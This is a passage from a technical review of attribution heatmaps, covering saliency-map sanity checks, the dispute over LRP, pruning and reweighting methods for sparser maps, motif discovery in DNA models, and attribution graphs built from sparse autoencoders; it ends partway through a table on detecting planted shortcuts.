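In a recording of brain activity, neighbouring samples are related, but averaging their relevance can erase the pattern that matters. Suppose a model detects a rhythm of 10 cycles per second by multiplying the signal by a matching sine wave and adding up the products. The gradient at each sample is then the value of the sine wave, which averages to zero over a full cycle. Gradient times input avoids this cancellation if the rhythm is in step with the sine wave, because the products are never negative. But the relevance then covers the whole recording, with no stretch more informative than another. The model is detecting a frequency, which a map over time doesn't show directly.

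Readers of a text can check the heatmap against what the words mean. Neighbouring words are less redundant than neighbouring pixels, though, and removing "not" from "not dull" reverses the meaning. Long texts are hard to check mainly because they take so long to read. At 240 words a minute, a 10,000-word document takes 42 minutes, whereas a viewer can take in a photograph at a glance. A reader in a hurry is likely to look only at the most strongly coloured words, and some of those may be noise.

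Some images are hard to check too. Chen and colleagues note that when a network classifies pictures of cells, researchers have to translate the highlighted pixels into features people can interpret. Neighbouring pixels are as redundant in these pictures as in any photograph, but the viewer may not know which structures distinguish the classes. Checking a heatmap therefore depends mainly on whether the reader already knows what a good answer would look like, which makes photographs of everyday objects an unusually favourable case.

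### Known motifs as a substitute for the object

Biologists do have some knowledge to check DNA maps against. Researchers often draw the scores as sequence logos, which give a first view of the motifs and their arrangement (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*). They can then look up a high-scoring stretch in a database of motifs that proteins are known to bind.

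A match can easily be a coincidence. Suppose a database contains 100 motifs, each an exact sequence of six bases, and a match on either strand of the DNA counts. A random sequence of 250 bases will contain about 12 matches, which together cover about a quarter of its positions, so a peak of pure noise has about a one-in-four chance of landing on a known motif. Real motifs vary in length and often allow alternative bases, so the chance depends on the database and on how strict the match must be.

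Even a real binding site may be irrelevant to the prediction. Nagai and colleagues point out that the same DNA sequence can have different effects in different cell types. A database match shows that a protein can bind the sequence, but the model may not have used that site when predicting activity in, for example, a liver cell. Logos also leave out interactions, such as two motifs that work only at a certain distance from each other.

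Databases contain only known motifs, so if a model has learned a new one, its peak matches nothing and looks like noise. Some of the unmatched patterns that Tseng and colleagues found in leukaemia cells may be new motifs.

Published examples can make such checks look more reliable than they are. Chen and colleagues warn that researchers often show only the regions where high scores coincide with existing annotations. They think the motive is mostly to present the best examples rather than to deceive, but readers don't see how often the scores and annotations disagree.

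### A map can fit the object without explaining the prediction

Even over a photograph, a viewer who sees red on a dog has checked only that the heatmap is plausible. The heatmap is faithful if it shows what the network used, which may not have been the dog.

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) object to benchmarks that reward relevance inside an object's outline, because a classifier may rely on the background. They cite classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or that label a green hillside with no sheep as a herd of sheep. A faithful map for the hillside would highlight the grass, and a viewer looking for sheep would dismiss that as noise. They add that a method that always points to the centre of the image does well on typical photographs, because the object is usually there.

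Simple arithmetic can also put the relevance on the object. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, every black pixel has a value of 0, so gradient times input gives it a score of 0 whatever the gradient is. All of the relevance falls on the digit, even if the gradient consists of random numbers. A map that seems to show that the network has found the digit would therefore look much the same for a network that had learned nothing.

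Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested how far real methods have this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random values in stages, from the output layer down to the input, and computed a new heatmap at each stage. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, it should change as the learned weights are replaced. They ran this test on Inception-v3, in 17 stages, and on smaller networks that classify digits and clothes.

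The gradient map changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. So did the map from GradCAM, which combines the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, produced almost the same map with either set of weights.

In the maps that gradient times input and integrated gradients produced for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after several stages of randomization. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also remained similar to the original. But the signs of the scores changed, so the correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A person comparing the pictures might not have noticed this change.

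In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the wrong labels, with more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but could only guess on new ones. For a handwritten 0, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still clearly showed the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

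They also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to it. A network with a single three-by-three filter shows one way this can happen. The network applies the filter everywhere, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them all up. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

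∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l each running from −1 to 1

Here wₖₗ are the filter's nine weights, and a is 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area, the filter is active either at all nine positions or at none, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Near an edge, it may be active at only some of them, which changes the gradient. The map therefore shows outlines even if the filter's weights are random.

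Viewers hope a heatmap will outline the object in a photograph, and Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias for this reason. Because a photograph is easy to read, a bad heatmap over it can be more convincing. A DNA map has no familiar outline, but a known motif could mislead a biologist in a similar way.

### The dispute over LRP

Adebayo and colleagues didn't run these tests on LRP. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) did so in *When Explanations Lie*, using 200 images per network, and found that several versions of LRP barely respond to the later layers. RectGrad and PatternAttribution, which their developers designed to suppress noise, also failed the tests, but DeepLIFT passed. The criticism doesn't apply to LRP-0 because it matches gradient times input.

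The problem arises when a rule passes back only positive relevance. Suppose a network distinguishes cats from dogs and has two neurons in each layer. Each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one. The cat explanation starts with relevance of 1 and 0 on the two neurons, and the dog explanation with 0 and 1. One layer down, the cat explanation has 0.6 and 0.4, and the dog explanation has 0.4 and 0.6. The gap between them shrinks to a fifth of its size at every layer, so after five layers the two heatmaps are practically identical, with 0.5002 and 0.4998 for the cat and the reverse for the dog.

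Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector v into a multiple of the same vector c:

C = cγᵀ, so Cv = c(γᵀv)

The relevance that enters at the top of the network can change only the overall scale or sign of the map at the bottom, not its pattern. On VGG-16, the LRP maps for a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel were almost the same.

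Negative relevance can prevent this, but it adds noise. If each neuron in the example passes 200% of its relevance straight down and −100% to the other neuron, the gap triples at every layer. After five layers, the cat explanation has scores of 122 and −121, which still add up to 1. Real layers have many more neurons, and Sixt and colleagues found that weighting positive and negative contributions in this ratio did not keep the maps distinct. Much stronger weights did, but they made the maps rather noisy. A clean LRP map may therefore be clean partly because it doesn't reflect the layers that decide between the classes.

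Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defend LRP, which several of them helped to develop. They first object to the way these tests compare maps. A common measure, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in matching patches of two maps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₂ is a small constant. For two maps of independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to 0, which counts as a nearly perfect result. A method that ignored the network and produced new random numbers every time would pass. The test therefore favours noisy methods such as the plain gradient when researchers use it to rank methods.

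They also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when the upper layers change. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change in the upper layers can make the lake relevant. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential. One of their theorems covers two groups of neurons of the same size, one at least five times as active as the other. With random weights, the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 6% of the time.

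Finally, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They accept that an explanation should change when the model does, but would use the randomisation test only to detect whether it changes at all.

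Their objection to ranking methods by this test is convincing, because a method that produced fresh random numbers each time would rank first. But the blurring test doesn't rule out Sixt and colleagues' criticism, because most of these photographs have one main object, and a map that outlines the object regardless of the class would mark many of the right patches.

CLEVR-XAI is better suited to testing this. Arras and colleagues use computer-generated pictures of three to ten simple objects and a network that answers questions about them. Each question determines which objects matter, so a map that outlines everything will score badly. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues report that LRP was among the best methods in that evaluation. This is evidence that LRP can distinguish relevant from irrelevant objects in at least one kind of network, but it doesn't contradict the near-identical cat and dog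 maps from VGG-16.

A later paper, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), proposes that such maps represent the input information the network uses, rather than a score for each input. If so, an LRP map could still show what the network picks up from a photograph, but a pixel's brightness wouldn't measure its contribution.

### What user studies of image heatmaps measure

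Researchers have also run experiments to test whether people can check a heatmap. The participants' task determines what these experiments can show.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a demanding task in which participants saw five images with a network's predictions, then had to predict the network's output on seven new images. Those in the experimental condition also saw explanations for the first five. One of the networks classified huskies and wolves after training on biased photographs, so participants who relied on recognising the animal, which is supposed to help people read photographs, would often predict its output wrongly.

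In one comparison, participants predicted the network's behavior less accurately with uninformative explanations than with no explanation at all. If people could reliably filter out useless relevance over an image, these explanations should have done no harm. The result is direct evidence against the second premise, at least for a network that doesn't behave as people expect. It doesn't show that people fail to filter out scattered specks, because an explanation can be uninformative without being speckled.

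*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses an easier task. Its 200 participants, from 21 countries, each looked at heatmaps over 31 photographs that contained at least two different objects. They had to say which class the model was focusing on, without knowing the text prompt that had produced the map. The correct answer is the object named in the prompt, so the task tests whether a heatmap shows its target clearly, but not whether the model relied on that target.

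*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) collected opinions instead. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision viewed gradient maps for 20 small images and three networks, two of them adversarially trained. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave them enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The ratings have no correct answers to be checked against, so a convincing outline from an uninformative method could score as well as a faithful map.

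### Testing a genome map without recognising anything

Nagai and colleagues describe tests of a DNA map that don't require the reader to recognise a pattern, so the original argument is too strong if it means that nobody can check such a map by any method. A researcher can delete a high-scoring motif from a sequence and see whether the model's prediction falls, which tests whether the motif is necessary. Inserting the motif into random sequences tests whether it is sufficient. Averaging over many random backgrounds reduces the influence of other patterns that occur by chance in any one of them. With 100 independent backgrounds, that influence falls to a tenth of what it would be with one.

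Unlike visual inspection, such tests address faithfulness directly. Testing single changes also takes little compute, because a sequence of 250 bases has only 750 possible one-base substitutions. Interactions require more tests. If either of two copies of a motif is enough on its own, deleting one has no effect, and the researcher has to change both. The same sequence has 280,125 possible pairs of substitutions, so testing all of them is practical only for selected regions.

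The tests show what the model uses, which may differ from how a cell works. Where the biology is unknown, Chen and colleagues recommend laboratory experiments to check what the explanation suggests.

The three user studies all used images, and Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues used no human readers, so none of this work compares people reading photographs with people reading genomes. To separate the effect of layout from that of prior knowledge, researchers could plant known drivers and the same amount of noise in three kinds of picture: ordinary photographs, the same photographs with their pixels scrambled, and intact pictures of unfamiliar cells. Scrambling removes both the useful layout and the recognisable object, while the cell pictures lack only the recognisable object. If readers found the drivers in the cell pictures almost as often as in the photographs, averaging would explain most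 of their success with photographs, and a better layout might help readers of DNA. If they did as badly as with the scrambled pixels, readers of DNA would need a better reference instead.

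## Whether sparser heatmaps recover the drivers

If noise hides the drivers, removing it should shift relevance onto them, so localisation should rise. The cleaner map should also describe the model as well as the original did, so faithfulness should not fall. Both results matter, because a method that removes weak drivers along with the noise can also produce a clean map with most of its relevance on the right object.

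### Pruning relevance at every layer

Pruned LRP, the method of Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues, removes small relevance scores inside the network, before they reach the input. At each layer, it runs ordinary LRP to get provisional scores r̃ for the neurons and sorts them from smallest to largest. It then finds the lowest-scoring neurons that together hold a share p of the layer's relevance, and sets their scores to zero. The threshold is

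θ = max { r̃₍ᵢ₎ : r̃₍₁₎ + … + r̃₍ᵢ₎ ≤ p × Σⱼ r̃ⱼ }

The method treats positive and negative relevance separately, so a strongly negative score survives. (RectGrad also drops weak contributions at every layer, but it discards negative ones whatever their size.)

Suppose five neurons have scores of 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and p is 0.2. The last three add up to 2, which is 20% of the total, so the method removes them. LRP conserves relevance, so those 2 units have to go to the two remaining neurons. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues propose two ways of redistributing them.

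The simpler variant, PLRP-λ, multiplies all the remaining scores by the same factor, here 10/8, which turns 5 and 3 into 6.25 and 3.75. The other variant, PLRP-M, sets the activations of the removed neurons to zero and applies the LRP rule again, so each neuron in the layer above divides its relevance among its remaining inputs.

PLRP-M is closer to the original LRP, but it can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 3 receives contributions of 4, 1 and −2 from the layer below. LRP-0 gives those inputs 4, 1 and −2. If other neurons give the first input about −4, its total is near zero and the method removes it. The remaining contributions, 1 and −2, add up to −1, so the rule now gives the second input −3 and the third input 6.

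The share p applies at every layer, so even a small p has a large cumulative effect. If all the relevance is positive, pruning 20% at each of ten layers leaves about 11% of the original relevance (0.8¹⁰) on routes that survive every cut. The rest of the relevance in the finished map comes from redistribution.

A fixed p may suit one photograph and not another, so Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues also offer a stopping rule based on what they call sparsity gain:

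gain = rise in sparsity / share of relevance removed

The method removes neurons, smallest first, until the gain falls below a chosen minimum. The suggested minimum is 1. Suppose sparsity is the fraction of neurons with a score of zero, so removing one of the five neurons above raises it by 0.2. The smallest neuron holds 4% of the relevance, so its gain is 0.2/0.04, or 5. The next two have gains of 3.3 and 2. The neuron with a score of 3 has a gain of 0.67, so pruning stops before it. With this measure of sparsity, a minimum of 1 removes every neuron with less than average relevance.

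### Why this differs from a threshold on the finished map

Pruned LRP does not prune the input features, because that would be the same as hiding the small scores in an ordinary heatmap. How it changes an input feature's score depends on which neurons the relevance came through.

Suppose one base in a DNA motif scores 0.3, all from a single strong neuron, and a background base scores 0.5, with 0.05 from each of ten weak neurons. Thresholding the finished map would delete the motif base first. Pruning can remove the ten weak neurons, and so the background score, while keeping the motif base's relevance. In a logo plot by Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues, PLRP-λ with p at 0.25 kept motif bases that had scored lower than noise elsewhere in the sequence. They did not compare pruning with thresholding numerically, so it is unclear how often this happens.

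The approach assumes that weak neurons carry noise and strong ones carry drivers, which may not hold for DNA models. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) point out in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* that several neurons in a deep network often cooperate to describe one pattern. If a motif's relevance is spread over twenty weak neurons, pruning could erase the motif and leave a background peak that comes from one strong neuron.

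### What pruned LRP gained and lost

Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues tried values of p from 0 to 0.95 on two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They measured localisation on ECSSD, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, because ImageNet's bounding boxes include a lot of background. They also measured sparsity and faithfulness on 3,900 ImageNet photographs.

The Gini index and localisation rose steeply while p was below 0.2. At higher values of p, localisation fell because the method had begun to prune relevance on the object itself. PLRP-λ concentrated relevance faster than PLRP-M and did better on both measures.

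Some of the gain in localisation is almost automatic. Moving relevance from small scores to large ones will increase the object's share if the largest scores already lie on the object and the smallest mostly lie off it, even when the ranking of pixels stays the same. The result shows that small scores fall outside the object more often than large ones do, but not that pruning uncovered a driver that had been hard to find.

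Faithfulness was slightly worse than with ordinary LRP in most settings. With p at 0.15, the predicted class's score fell about as steeply as with ordinary LRP while the experimenters altered the highest-ranked pixels. The results differed only later, when they altered less relevant pixels. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues regard this as consistent with their aim of keeping only the most important features. But discarding pure noise should not have reduced faithfulness, so some of the discarded scores probably marked weak drivers.

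PLRP-M with p below 0.3 was the exception. It was no less faithful than ordinary LRP and improved localisation, though more slowly than PLRP-λ. This is the best evidence from these experiments that part of an LRP map is noise that can be removed.

On synthetic DNA, they tested two small convolutional networks, one with four filters and one with 32. Relevance on the planted motifs generally increased with p, and the two variants gave similar results, perhaps because the networks have few layers in which the variants could diverge. The evidence is weakest for genomic data, which motivated the method, because they did not test faithfulness on DNA or use real genomes. Choosing p is also harder for such data. Outlined objects and planted motifs make it possible to tell when pruning has gone too far, but a biologist with an unannotated genome would see only that the map gets cleaner as pruning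 increases.

### Reweighting the integration path

Myana and colleagues reduce noise without setting any scores to zero. Their method, entropy-regularised integrated gradients, follows the same path from baseline to input as integrated gradients. At each step the output changes by a small amount, and the method divides that change among the features using weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

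Here gᵢ is the gradient for feature i, and the temperature τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. An earlier method, IDGI, uses weights proportional to gᵢ².

IDGI and the new method behave differently when all the gradients are small. For three features with gradients of 3, 1 and 0.5, IDGI gives weights of 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02, and the new method with τ = 3 gives 0.89, 0.06 and 0.05. If the gradients are ten times smaller, IDGI's weights stay the same, but the new method's become 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, because it singles out a feature only when that feature's gradient is large in absolute terms.

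Both methods also avoid the noise that integrated gradients pick up on flat stretches of the path. If the output doesn't change during a step, the methods have nothing to divide among the features, so no feature receives a score.

Across eleven networks, the method was about 24% better than the next-best method at localisation, which measures how well the map overlaps with the outline of the object. Stability under small changes to the input was about 47 times better. But on three tests that add or remove pixels in order of relevance, the method led by an average of only 0.44% on ImageNet and was 0.40% behind on a set of pet photographs.

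These tests use only the order of the scores, so they can miss noise. In the earlier map of 10 drivers scoring 1 and 990 other features scoring 0.05, reducing the 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the drivers' share of the relevance from 17% to 95%, but an experimenter who removes features from highest to lowest still removes them in the same order. Noise can therefore fall a lot while the test result barely improves. The cleaner map helps people who look at the whole picture or add up scores over regions, but not those who work down a ranked list.

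The stability figure needs more caution. Two of the three stability measures depend on the units of the scores, so dividing every score by 100 would make a method look 100 times more stable without changing its heatmaps. On one of those two, the maximum change in the map, the new method beat the next best by a factor of 31 to 200, depending on the network. On the only measure that adjusts for scale, the factor was between 1.4 and 12.7.

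A very stable map may also contain little information. As τ rises, the weights become more equal, until every feature has the same score and the map loses its information along with its noise. Myana and colleagues tried a range of values and got the best results on localisation and the pixel tests with a τ of about 3.

### Why concentration is a poor measure of noise

Myana and colleagues argue against using the Gini index or entropy to measure noise. Such measures ignore where the scores lie, and they can also contradict each other. IDGI had the highest Gini index on five of six networks, but the new method was the more concentrated by entropy on all six. These are some of the results for ResNet-101:

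| Method | Gini index (higher is sparser) | Overlap with object (higher is better) | Removal test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.699 | 0.078 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.600 | 0.129 | 0.514 |
| IDGI | 0.835 | 0.021 | 0.321 |
| Entropy-regularised | 0.747 | 0.162 | 0.327 |

IDGI produces the sparsest maps, but they have the worst overlap. Myana and colleagues conclude that IDGI concentrates relevance on a few irregularities in the gradient. Yet IDGI did best on the removal test, which would be surprising if its brightest pixels were mostly noise.

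The overlap measure may explain the conflict. It scales each map to lie between 0 and 1, marks the pixels above a series of thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and compares the marked area with the object. If a map has 100 very bright pixels, all on an object of 10,000 pixels, and every other pixel is below 0.05, the overlap is only 0.01. IDGI could therefore have found real drivers and still scored badly because it didn't cover the whole object.

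They measure noise directly by comparing each score with its neighbours, using a filter with the rows (1, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2) and (1, −2, 1). The filter gives zero where the scores are constant or change at a steady rate, and a large value at an isolated speck. This makes sense for photographs if the evidence covers smooth regions. It would be harder to apply to DNA, where the heights of neighbouring letters in a genuine motif often differ sharply. And if a network relied on scattered pixels, an accurate map would be scored as noisy.

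### Sparse maps that miss the evidence

*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) contains a clearer counterexample to the idea that sparser heatmaps are better. It compares four methods that make coarse heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer. One of them, Eigen-CAM, finds the main pattern of variation in that layer's activations and doesn't use the class score.

To test faithfulness, they blacked out square patches of each photograph in order of relevance and measured how far the predicted probability fell. Higher scores are better in both columns. The sparseness scores are averaged over nine combinations of network and dataset, and the deletion scores over twelve.

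| Method | Sparseness | Region deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.447 | 0.614 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.445 | 0.604 |
| NObSP-CAM | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.691 | 0.582 |

Eigen-CAM was by far the sparsest method and had the lowest deletion score in ten of the twelve combinations. It had the highest deletion score in one combination, ResNet-18 on the small CIFAR-10 images.

The gap between 0.582 and 0.614 is small, and tests of this kind depend on arbitrary choices. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists the size of the altered regions, the replacement value, and whether the experimenter tracks the predicted class or the correct one. Even so, the results refute the general rule that concentrating relevance makes a map more faithful. Under that rule, a method with a sparseness of 0.69 should have clearly outperformed three with about 0.44.

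*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a similar result. GradCAM++ produced compact maps that stayed close to the fingers, while GradCAM's maps covered the whole hand and some of the surroundings. Yet GradCAM was more faithful on every measure over 200 test images. One possible reason is that a compact map barely ranks the pixels outside its bright area, so a test that keeps removing pixels soon has little ranking left to follow. The late loss of faithfulness in pruned LRP fits this explanation.

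### Keeping only the pixels that stay on top

Another way to clean a heatmap is to check which bright pixels stay bright when the photograph changes slightly. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) label the top K% of a heatmap's pixels 1 and the rest 0. They repeat this for 100 copies of the photograph, each with random noise added. They certify a pixel if it gets the same label in significantly more than 75% of the copies, and leave it grey otherwise.

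The certificate guarantees that the pixel's class in this smoothed map stays the same for any change to the photograph up to a certain size:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(t)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, t is the required proportion of copies, and Φ⁻¹ converts that proportion into a number of standard deviations. R limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. With σ = 0.15 and t = 0.75, R is 0.10. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this allows about 650 of the 150,528 values to change by one step of 1/255, so the guarantee covers only very small alterations.

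This procedure removed almost everything from the maps that most gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, produced for ResNet-18, because Anani and colleagues could certify almost none of the pixels when they computed the maps at the input. LRP did much better, and the best method was RISE, which covers random parts of the photograph and records the effect on the output.

They then joined four photographs of different classes into a grid and checked whether the certified top pixels for one class fell in that class's quarter. With K at 10%, LRP and RISE were nearly perfect. But a certified pixel isn't necessarily one that drove the prediction. When they computed plain gradients at the last convolutional layer, the maps had an almost constant grid pattern. Many pixels passed the stability test, but they fell in the correct quarter no more often than chance.

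Deleting the pixels in that grid pattern nevertheless sharply reduced the network's confidence. Anani and colleagues suspect that the regular holes themselves disrupted the prediction. A map can therefore be sparse, be certified as stable and appear faithful, yet highlight the wrong part of the picture.

### Pruning the network itself

Researchers can also make the network itself sparse, hoping that its heatmaps will become sparser too. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes of photographs. They deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained the network again, repeating this until 70% of the weights were gone. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%.

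Light pruning made the maps sparser. Their Gini index peaked with about 10% of the weights removed for the plain gradient and about 20% for integrated gradients. Faithfulness was best at 20% pruning for the plain gradient. For integrated gradients, it hardly changed up to 20% and was best between 50% and 70%, even though the maps had begun to look noisy again by then.

The retraining may matter as much as the pruning. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested vision transformers on 2,000 photographs. In one test, the researchers added pixels back to a blank image in the order a heatmap ranked them, and measured how much better this did than a random order. The advantage was 0.20 for the unpruned network and 0.32 after fine-tuning without pruning. Pruned networks trained to imitate another network's outputs also improved on this measure, but did worse once the researchers adjusted for how confident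 each network was to begin with.

A pruned and retrained network is a new model that may reach the same predictions from different pixels. Even if its heatmap is clearly better, it can't show what drove a prediction by the original network, so this approach is useful only to someone who is free to replace the model.

### Grouping scores into motifs and concepts

A weak driver lost in the noise of one map may be easy to find if it recurs in many. Suppose each base of a motif scores one standard deviation above the average noise score. In a single sequence, 16% of noise scores are higher than that. If 100 sequences contain the motif, aligning their maps on it and averaging them shrinks the noise to a tenth, so each base of the motif then scores ten standard deviations above the average noise score.

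TF-MoDISco (MoDISco for short) has to find the copies of a motif before it can average them. Shrikumar and colleagues explain in their technical note that it first adds up the scores in a window that slides along each sequence. It then compares these totals with totals from shuffled sequences to decide which are unusually high. If there are no shuffled sequences, it fits a Laplace distribution to the scores, assuming that the small ones are mostly noise. It groups the windows that pass, along with some sequence on either side, into motifs.

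By default, if fewer than 3% of windows pass, the program lowers the threshold until 3% do. It would therefore cut out stretches even from maps of pure noise, so protection against false motifs depends on the grouping. Random peaks rarely resemble each other, but with enough of them some will. This may explain some of the spurious patterns that the program returned on the planted TAL1 and GATA1 motifs.

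The choice of similarity measure also matters, because one large score can dominate a correlation. Shrikumar and colleagues compare the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) with two others. The first, (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0), matches at only one position but has a correlation of 0.98. The second, (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1), matches at six positions but has a correlation of only 0.87. They instead use the continuous Jaccard similarity, which divides the amount two sets of scores share by the amount they cover together. It gives 4/11 for the first comparison and 7/11 for the second.

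The program works better with a denser input. Gradient times input scores only the base present at each position. Shrikumar and colleagues got better results by adding hypothetical scores, which estimate what each absent base would have scored. These show which pattern the network responds to, even where the sequence contains an imperfect copy. The technical note gives no figures for the improvement, but the result suggests that the sparsest version of a DNA map isn't the most useful one for finding motifs.

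It is hard to check how many motifs such a program misses on real DNA. Tseng and colleagues compiled their list of relevant motifs by pooling the best database matches from all the methods they compared and keeping those with support in the literature. A motif that every method missed would not be on the list, so it wouldn't count as a miss.

For photographs, CRAFT groups patterns in a similar way. It takes crops from images that the network assigns to one class, breaks the network's activations on those crops into a few recurring components, or concepts, and varies each one to see how much the output depends on it. Suwal and colleagues applied it to the class "parachute" in their pruned networks. In the original network, the most important concept was brightly coloured canopies against a blue sky. From 30% pruning onwards, the concepts increasingly mixed parachutes with water, fabric folds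 and unrelated textures. This is a visual judgement about one class, but it revealed a change that the accuracy and the Gini index had not.

### Cut-offs in the attribution graphs of language models

Language model researchers often group activity inside the model too. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations at one layer as a weighted sum of learned directions. Researchers call these directions features, although they are not inputs. An attribution graph links the features at one layer to those at the next and predicts how changing one would affect the others.

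Many of these autoencoders enforce sparsity with a hard cut-off, keeping the k highest-scoring features and setting the rest to zero. One public example keeps 16 of 32,768 features. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) examined how much of an attribution graph depends on that cut-off.

Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9. The autoencoder keeps the two highest scores and sets the other to 0, giving 5, 3 and 0. If a small change in the model moves the last two scores to 2.95 and 3.05, the result becomes 5, 0 and 3.05. Neither score moved by more than 0.15, but one feature seems to have vanished and another to have appeared.

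When Li set one feature at a time to zero in five public pairs of autoencoders, the selection at the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change. In a pair of autoencoders that keep every positive score instead of a fixed number, the comparable figure was 5%.

A standard attribution graph misses these jumps because it keeps the selection fixed. Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts the new score of every feature and then selects the top k again. On one pair of autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model, this reduced the median error of the predicted change from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

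But the more accurate graph was worse at predicting what the model would do. Li tested whether each graph could predict how an intervention changes the model's preference between verb forms, such as "is" and "are". The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. When the autoencoder's output jumps, the part of the activation it fails to capture also changes, which cancels much of the jump. Many jumps therefore hardly affect the model, although they are real changes in the autoencoder's output.

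The cut-off also makes graphs look less reproducible than they are. Li trained autoencoders on the same model from different random starting weights and tried to reconstruct one graph from another. The reconstruction captured 85% of the graph when the second autoencoder could use all of its features, but 47% when it could use only those it had selected. Much of the missing information was in features just below the cut-off. Restoring the tenth of the unselected features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of what was lost, compared with 11% for a random tenth.

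These results come from models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and the test of behaviour covers one grammatical task. But the mechanism doesn't depend on size and could affect any explanation with a hard cut-off. Pruned LRP has one at every layer, where a neuron just below the threshold loses all its relevance and one just above it gains some. Yet Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues found PLRP-λ more stable than ordinary LRP under small changes to the input. They could test this on only ten images, so they may have missed photographs in which an important neuron lies close to the threshold.

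## What noisy heatmaps mean for trusting explanations

Someone reading a noisy heatmap may dismiss relevance that marks a real driver of the prediction, or mistake a familiar pattern in the noise for one.

In a small experiment in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to tell cats from cars using training pictures in which every car had a white 5-by-5-pixel marker in the top left corner. The network relied on that corner, since its accuracy was 98% on test pictures with the marker and only 63% on those without it. On the pictures without the marker, the brightest point of the GradCAM map still fell in that corner 92% of the time. A reader would see a bright spot over nothing and probably make the first mistake, dismissing it as noise.

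The second mistake is easier to make with a denser map. In the earlier example of a database of 100 motifs, a noise peak had about a one-in-four chance of matching a known motif. The chance that at least one peak matches is 58% with three such peaks and 94% with ten. A biologist who studies the map with ten peaks will almost always find one with a plausible explanation, and can then dismiss the other nine as background.

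### Finding a planted shortcut

Engineers use heatmaps to look for shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs by adding a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. In a normal network, each shortcut moved fewer than 10%.

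They then made heatmaps of images containing the tag and compared each with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The scores are structural similarities, so 1 would be a perfect match:

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
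| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

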